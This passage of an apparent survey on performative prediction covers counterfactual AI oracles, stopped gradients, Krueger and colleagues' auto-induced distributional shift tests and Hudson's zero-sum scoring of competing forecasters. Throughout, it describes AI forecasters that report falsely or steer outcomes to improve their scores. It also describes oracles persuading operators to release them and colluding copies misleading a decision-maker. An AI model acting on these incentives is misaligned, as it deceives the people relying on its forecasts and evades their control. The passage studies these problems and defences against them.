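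Subtracting the entropy matters most for joint forecasts. With an ordinary joint Brier score, the traffic office had to keep the weight below about 0.08. With the subtraction, it can choose a weight large enough to make the forecaster work out the correlation. To do this, the office needs at least two independent mornings under the plan it adopts, with the same forecast in force on each.

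## Hidden forecasts, fixed training targets and competing forecasters

Subtracting the outcome's entropy works only for events that repeat, which rules out elections and most other public events. Other methods don't need repetition. The evaluator can score only the forecasts nobody read, train the forecaster so that its influence doesn't count, or score it against a competing forecaster. Researchers developed these methods for AI *oracles*, systems that only answer questions.

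In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it, so no forecast can match the actual risk once the unit acts on it. Under the Brier score, the forecaster does best by reporting exactly 70%, even though the patient then gets no extra care and is more likely to die. The expected penalty for that report is 0.13, while any higher report leads to extra care and an expected penalty above 0.41.

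### Scoring only unread forecasts

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*. After the oracle answers a question, a random device determines what happens to the answer. Usually the operators switch the oracle off with a score of zero, and only then read the answer. Occasionally there is an *erasure*, in which nobody reads the answer and an automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and computes the score.

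If e is the chance of erasure and r is the probability of the event when nobody has read a forecast, the oracle's expected penalty for reporting p is

e · S(p, r).

The report can't change r, because the oracle is penalised only when nobody reads the report. Any strictly proper rule therefore makes r the single best report, however small e is. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst, that the oracle could write a message persuading its readers to release it. Such a message would gain the oracle nothing, because its score is already fixed at zero by the time anyone reads the message.

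The guarantee holds only if the oracle can't tamper with the random device or the automatic system. It also covers only the influence the oracle has through its answer. An oracle that could rewire traffic lights would still gain by making the outcome more predictable when nobody reads its answer.

The main drawback is that the forecast describes a world in which nobody read it. This does no harm in the example where a forecast of p makes the event's probability 0.36 + 0.4p, provided the probability without a forecast is 0.6, which is also the fixed point. But in Chan's election example, the oracle would announce the same misleading 0.9 that passed his audit.

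Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the problem with 26 invented companies. Without a published forecast, the companies' profits are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 25. Publishing a forecast changes a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. They trained a small neural network only on the erased cases. Its error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. For a company that would have earned 6 without a published forecast, the network learns to forecast 6, and publication raises the profit to 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The squared error of the published forecasts, averaged over all the companies, settles at about 19.

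A warning may be most useful if it describes what would happen if nobody read it. In the hospital, the oracle reports a risk of 90%, the unit provides extra care, and the risk falls to 20%. The forecast turns out to be wrong, but it gives the unit the information it needs. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) similarly says that people who ask an oracle about future dangers want self-defeating prophecies.

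But the hospital has to leave some forecasts unread to score them. If it erases 1% of the forecasts for 1,000 such patients, ten of them get no extra care, and on average nine die instead of two. The oracle also learns only from those ten cases. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this by erasing forecasts only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning. The hospital can then read every forecast, but the forecasts are only as accurate as the oracle's model of what happens when nobody reads them.

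Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle may anticipate this, and its score then depends on what happens when people read the second oracle's answer. Suppose two oracles use the Brier score in the example with f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p, and the operators always publish one oracle's answer when they erase the other's. If each oracle takes the other's answer as given, both report 0.6. If they coordinate, both get their best expected score by reporting 0.8, the dishonest report that the erasures were meant to prevent. The operators can avoid this by erasing both answers together.

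When there are several questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke score each one separately and add up the scores. The sum elicits only the marginals, but the argument works equally well with a strictly proper joint score, which would elicit the whole joint distribution in the world where nobody reads the forecast. The operators must then hide the entire forecast. If they published the forecast for the north road and erased only the one for the south road, drivers would react to the published forecast and change the traffic on both roads.

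Their other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, suits joint forecasts less well. It chooses from a list short enough that no answer on it could be a dangerous message. To choose among 1,024 answers, such as the combinations of ten yes-or-no events, the operators might ask two oracles for five bits each. If the operators can't score the first half before asking for the second, the oracles could collude by each supplying half of a harmful message. Scoring the halves separately prevents this but ignores the dependence between them. The counterfactual oracle has no limit on the length of its answers.

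### Holding the outcome fixed during training

The second method changes how the forecaster improves its forecasts. In the first example, a different report changes the expected Brier penalty both through its accuracy and through its influence on the event. The table gives the rate of each change as p rises:

| Report | Through accuracy, 2(p − f(p)) | Through influence, 0.4(1 − 2p) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
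| 0.6 (fixed point) | 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| 0.8 (optimal report) | 0.24 | −0.24 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | −0.32 | 0.04 |

A training procedure that follows the total stops at 0.8, while one that follows only the accuracy column stops at 0.6. Programmers call the second method a *stopped gradient* because the software treats f(p) as a constant when computing how to adjust p.

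A forecast p* is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest expected penalty when the outcome distribution is held at f(p*). Under a strictly proper rule, the best report for a fixed distribution is that distribution, so p* is stable exactly when p* = f(p*). In a follow-up to the online post on fixed points, Treutlein and Hudson examine several training methods that lead to stable forecasts.

The simplest is repeated retraining. The developers publish a forecast, observe the resulting probabilities, retrain the forecaster to match them, and publish again. Each new forecast is f applied to the previous one. In the first example, a starting forecast of 0.8 leads to 0.68, 0.632, 0.613 and 0.605, and the distance from 0.6 shrinks by 60% each time. Retraining always converges if the strength of the influence, L, is below 1.

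With a strongly self-defeating forecast, it can overshoot. If f(p) = 1.2 − 1.5p, the fixed point is 0.48, but a start at 0.50 leads to 0.45, then 0.525, then 0.4125. Small adjustments work better. Treutlein and Hudson prove that if f is smooth and its slope at the fixed point is below 1, however negative, small enough steps from a nearby start converge to it. (The entropy must also curve there, as it does under the Brier score.)

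Ordinary training already takes such steps. After a report of 0.8, the event happens with probability 0.68. As the report rises, the Brier penalty changes at a rate of 2(0.8 − 1) = −0.4 if the event happens and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 if it doesn't. The probability-weighted average is 0.24, as in the accuracy column. A system that instead tries different reports and learns the average penalty of each will find that 0.8 has the lowest. Treutlein and Hudson therefore expect some forms of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to the rewards its outputs receive, to lead to optimal reports instead of fixed points.

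Neither the definition nor the result for retraining depends on the number of outcomes, so the impossibility result for scoring rules with more than two outcomes doesn't apply to this method. In the earlier example, a forecast pulls each joint probability on the two roads a tenth of the way towards its stated value. A forecaster who starts from independence there states correlations of 0, 0.72, 0.792 and 0.799 in successive rounds, approaching the true 0.80. But this works only with a strictly proper joint score. If the developers train on separate scores for each road, the forecaster has no incentive to change the forecast of independence, because its marginals are already right.

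The method needs no second forecaster, so it avoids collusion and unequal knowledge between forecasters. Its weakness is that the starting forecast determines which fixed point it reaches. In the bank example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the slopes of f at the fixed points 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64, so retraining moves the forecast towards 0.1 or 0.9 and away from 0.6. A forecaster that starts at 0.55 ends up at 0.1, where the bank probably survives, while one that starts at 0.65 ends up at 0.9, where the bank probably fails. Oesterheld and colleagues still consider this safer than letting the forecaster pick a fixed point to suit a goal.

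The hospital example has no fixed point, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 90% and 20%. Small training steps instead keep the forecast near 70%. It rises when patients get no extra care and falls when they do. These movements balance when patients get extra care two sevenths of the time, so 70% die on average. The forecasts are right on average, but most of the patients who could have been saved get no extra care.

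Oesterheld and colleagues also judge long series of forecasts by *regret*, which compares the forecaster's penalties with those of an expert who knows the true probabilities and forecasts the same outcomes. The expected regret per forecast is the performative divergence from the previous section, so in the first example an honest report of 0.6 has zero expected regret, although its expected penalty is higher than that of a report of 0.8. They show that in a prediction market where each trader has little weight, prices settle near a fixed point, because no trader can gain much by moving the outcome.

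### Whether training reveals the incentive anyway

Stopping the gradient removes the forecast's influence on outcomes from the gradient calculation, but developers also compare models, tune their settings and keep the ones that score best. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether this selection can bring back the incentive to influence outcomes.

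In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of 0, under squared error. The honest prediction is 0 for both. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly 0 in the next round and so perfectly predictable. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected penalty in the current round but removes the other number's variance from the expected penalty in the next round.

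Learners almost never exploited this under ordinary training. Large populations often failed the test, however, when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The penalty formula was the same, but learners that had made their own future easier to predict scored better and were more likely to be copied.

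The second test is a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns it half a point more in the current round but lowers its score in the next by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to maximize only their score in the current round, so they should always defect. Population-based training again often produced learners that cooperated.

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the average reward of each action, did the same even without a population. In three of five runs, it cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeats its last move, its rewards for each action mostly come from rounds that follow the same action. Cooperation can then look as good as defection, although the learner never plans ahead. A forecaster that learned from average penalties could likewise confuse the effects of its past forecasts with the merits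 of its current one.

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so a learner that makes the next round easier helps a competitor instead of itself. Context swapping nearly eliminated this behaviour in both tests, although up to 20% of moves were still cooperative with ten learners and replacement after every round.

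It did not work in their simulation of a news site, where showing an article increases a user's interest in its topic and drives away users who dislike it. In 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests and the mix of users more. The extra change appeared only in learners with more than 60% accuracy.

These learners were tiny, and the tests offered them an easy way to influence their own data, so the results don't show how often a large forecasting system would do the same. But they show that the penalty formula alone doesn't determine what training rewards. Training only on past events avoids the problem during training, because no forecast can change those events. But as Hudson notes, the system might behave differently once it makes forecasts that people act on.

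### Scoring forecasters against each other

Context swapping relies on competition between learners, while Hudson builds competition into the score. Each forecaster's total is her own penalty minus the average penalty of the others, with every penalty computed from the same outcome using the same strictly proper rule. The totals always add up to zero, so Hudson calls the rule *zero-sum*.

With two forecasters, A and B, and a true distribution q, A's expected total is

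[H(q) + D(p_A, q)] − [H(q) + D(p_B, q)] = D(p_A, q) − D(p_B, q).

The entropy cancels because B's penalty provides an estimate of it, which required a second outcome in the previous section. Suppose A publishes a forecast of 0.8 in the first example, and B, who knows how people will react, privately reports the resulting probability of 0.68. A's expected total is 0.2320 − 0.2176 = 0.0144. A can reduce this to zero by publishing the fixed point, 0.6. This works even for an election that happens only once, although A still has no reason to prefer one fixed point over another.

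In Hudson's main result, a manager chooses between actions after forecasters give a conditional forecast for each one. For every action, the manager believes the forecast he likes best, then takes the action that looks best. Hudson assumes that all the forecasters know the true distribution for every action, that the manager is never indifferent between two distributions, and that the forecasters reach an *equilibrium*, in which none of them can gain by changing only her own report. Under these assumptions, in every equilibrium the manager takes the action that is actually best, and every forecaster reports that action's true distribution.

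For two forecasters, the proof has three steps:

1. Each forecaster can copy the other's report and get a total of zero. Since the totals add up to zero, both must expect exactly zero in equilibrium.
2. Suppose one of them makes some action look better than the best action really is. The manager then takes an action that at least one forecaster has overrated. The other can report the truth about it without changing his choice, because he believes the more favourable forecast. She then expects a total below zero, which contradicts the first step.
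3. Suppose instead that one of them makes the best action look worse than it is. The other can report the truth about it. Nobody has overrated anything, so the manager takes that action, and she again expects a total below zero.

The table applies this to the two earlier projects, which succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, and to the false report of 0.2 that improved a lone forecaster's score.

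| Reports | Project run | A's penalty | B's penalty | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | First | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| A says 0.2 for the first, B is honest | First | 0.340 | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| Both say 0.2 for the first | Second | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0 |

In the hospital example, a lone forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by stating the true risk of 90% without extra care and claiming an even higher risk with it. The unit then doesn't provide the care, and her expected penalty is 0.09 instead of 0.16. If a competing forecaster states the true risk of 20% with extra care, the unit provides it.

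Hudson also proves that any scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike and achieves this result whatever the manager's preferences must be of this zero-sum type. Developers are therefore unlikely to get the right incentives by accident.

The method can be built on any strictly proper joint score. Forecasters then report the whole joint distribution under the action taken, whereas payment by results reveals only the expected utility of the recommended action. The manager also doesn't have to put a number on how good each outcome is.

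### Collusion and rejected actions

Two colluding forecasters can't both lower their totals, because any decrease in one total raises the other by the same amount. But in the last row of the table of projects, both mislead the manager and each still expects a total of zero, the same as if both were honest. If they have some outside reason to want the second project, they can therefore collude without raising their expected totals. Their only incentive not to collude is that either could expect a total of −0.09 by reporting the truth while the other misleads the manager. Two copies of the same AI system might not act on that incentive if each expects the other to answer exactly as it does.

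Coordination can also help the manager. He may prefer to average the forecasts instead of believing the most favourable one. Hudson shows that averaging works with two forecasters if the manager ranks actions by expected utility. With three or more, a single honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the rest. Averaging still works if groups of forecasters can coordinate against a dishonest one, or if the manager occasionally leaves out one forecaster at random.

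The score gives the forecasters little reason to be accurate about actions that the manager rejects. A very bad forecast for such an action is risky, because a rival could exaggerate the action's merits, get the manager to take it and win the comparison. With the two projects, however, this risk is small. To get the second project chosen, B has to claim a chance of success of just over 0.5, an error of about 0.25. Under the Brier score, A could forecast certain failure for the project and still not lose to B. Under the log score, A would lose if she gave the project less than about an 8% chance of success.

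The manager can get honest forecasts for more actions by choosing at random among the actions he finds acceptable, whereas inverse-probability weighting requires him to give every action some chance, including disastrous ones. Hudson also considers a manager who always takes an action on which the forecasts differ, if there is one. This rewards honesty about every action, but the slightest error by a forecaster could lead the manager to take a terrible action.

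Hudson proves that the manager can search a large number of actions by repeatedly splitting them in half, asking what would happen if he continued the search in each half, and keeping the better half. For the ten traffic lights with 1,024 possible plans, this takes ten comparisons instead of 1,024 separate forecasts.

### When one forecaster knows more

The assumption of shared knowledge is harder to satisfy. If A is honest and B is wrong about some actions, A's expected total is −D(p_B, q), so A gains when the manager takes the action whose outcome B forecasts least accurately. Traders in a decision market have the same incentive.

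Suppose B knows nothing about the two projects and says 0.5 for both, and the manager averages the forecasts. If A is honest, the first project has the higher average, 0.5 compared with 0.375, so the manager runs it. Both forecasters are right about it, so A's total is zero. If A says 0.2 for the first project, its average falls to 0.35 and the manager runs the second. A's expected penalty on the second project is 0.1875 and B's is 0.25, so A gains 0.0625 by misleading the manager.

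Joint forecasts make unequal knowledge more likely, because forecasters can agree on every marginal and still disagree about dependence. A new calculation for the two signal plans shows one possible consequence. As before, the separate controllers average 0.96 jams per morning and the shared controller averages 1, with the roads always jamming together under the shared controller. Suppose forecaster A knows this, while forecaster B has the right marginals but assumes that the roads jam independently under either plan.

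A wants the office to adopt the shared controller, because B is wrong only about that plan. She claims that both roads will jam on 47% of mornings instead of 50%. The shared controller then appears to cause an average of only 0.94 jams per morning, and an office that believes the more favourable forecast adopts it. A's expected joint Brier penalty is 0.502 and B's is 0.750, so her total, which is her penalty minus B's, is −0.248. If the office averages the forecasts, A can still get the plan adopted by claiming 45%, for a total of −0.245. She would gain nothing from either claim against a rival who knew about the dependence.

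A forecaster can create such an advantage deliberately by acting on the events. An engineer who secretly connects both roads to one controller knows about a link that her rival doesn't, and the zero-sum score rewards her for it. Competition therefore neutralises the influence of the forecasts themselves, but not that of secret actions.

### Hudson's experiments

Hudson trained a neural network against itself so that the competitors would have similar knowledge. Each simulated problem has eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight numbers that describe the situation. A second, randomly generated network determines the true probabilities. A simulated user with random preferences then chooses an action, and is more likely to choose one that looks better. Hudson used the log score and deliberately included the forecast's effect on the user's choice in the training calculation,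 so the network could learn to steer that choice.

One group of networks trained on the ordinary score. Each network in the second group competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. Each network in the third competed against a slightly different version of itself, made using *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

With the ordinary score, the networks became the most accurate about the action the user chose, because they steered the user towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With either kind of competition, both measures of accuracy rose and the user's results kept improving.

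In the second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer, and compared both kinds of competition with a more direct remedy, which was to leave the forecast's effect on the choice out of the training calculation. The dropout version of competition removed the steering faster and more completely than the direct remedy, and the user got better results. The difference was statistically significant.

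Competition against an identical copy did about as well as the direct remedy because it also removes the incentive to influence which action is taken. If R(a) is the chance of action a, the network's expected total is the sum over actions of R(a) times the difference between its penalty and its copy's for that action. When the forecasts are identical, every difference is zero, so changing R(a) doesn't change the total. Only accuracy then affects training, as with a stopped gradient.

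With dropout, the two versions differ slightly, so each gains when the user takes an action that it predicts better than the other. Hudson suggests that this gives the more accurate version an incentive to get neglected actions chosen, and that choosing them corrects the errors about them. The same incentive misled the office when A knew more than B. It helped here, probably because the two versions had almost the same information and neither had a lasting advantage. But the gap between the dropout version and the identical copy was not statistically significant, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

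The results changed little when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts, added more competitors or trained the networks on historical data first. All these tests used the same kind of artificial world. Its eight outcomes could represent the combinations of three yes-or-no events, but Hudson measured only overall accuracy, not whether the networks learned how such events depend on each other.
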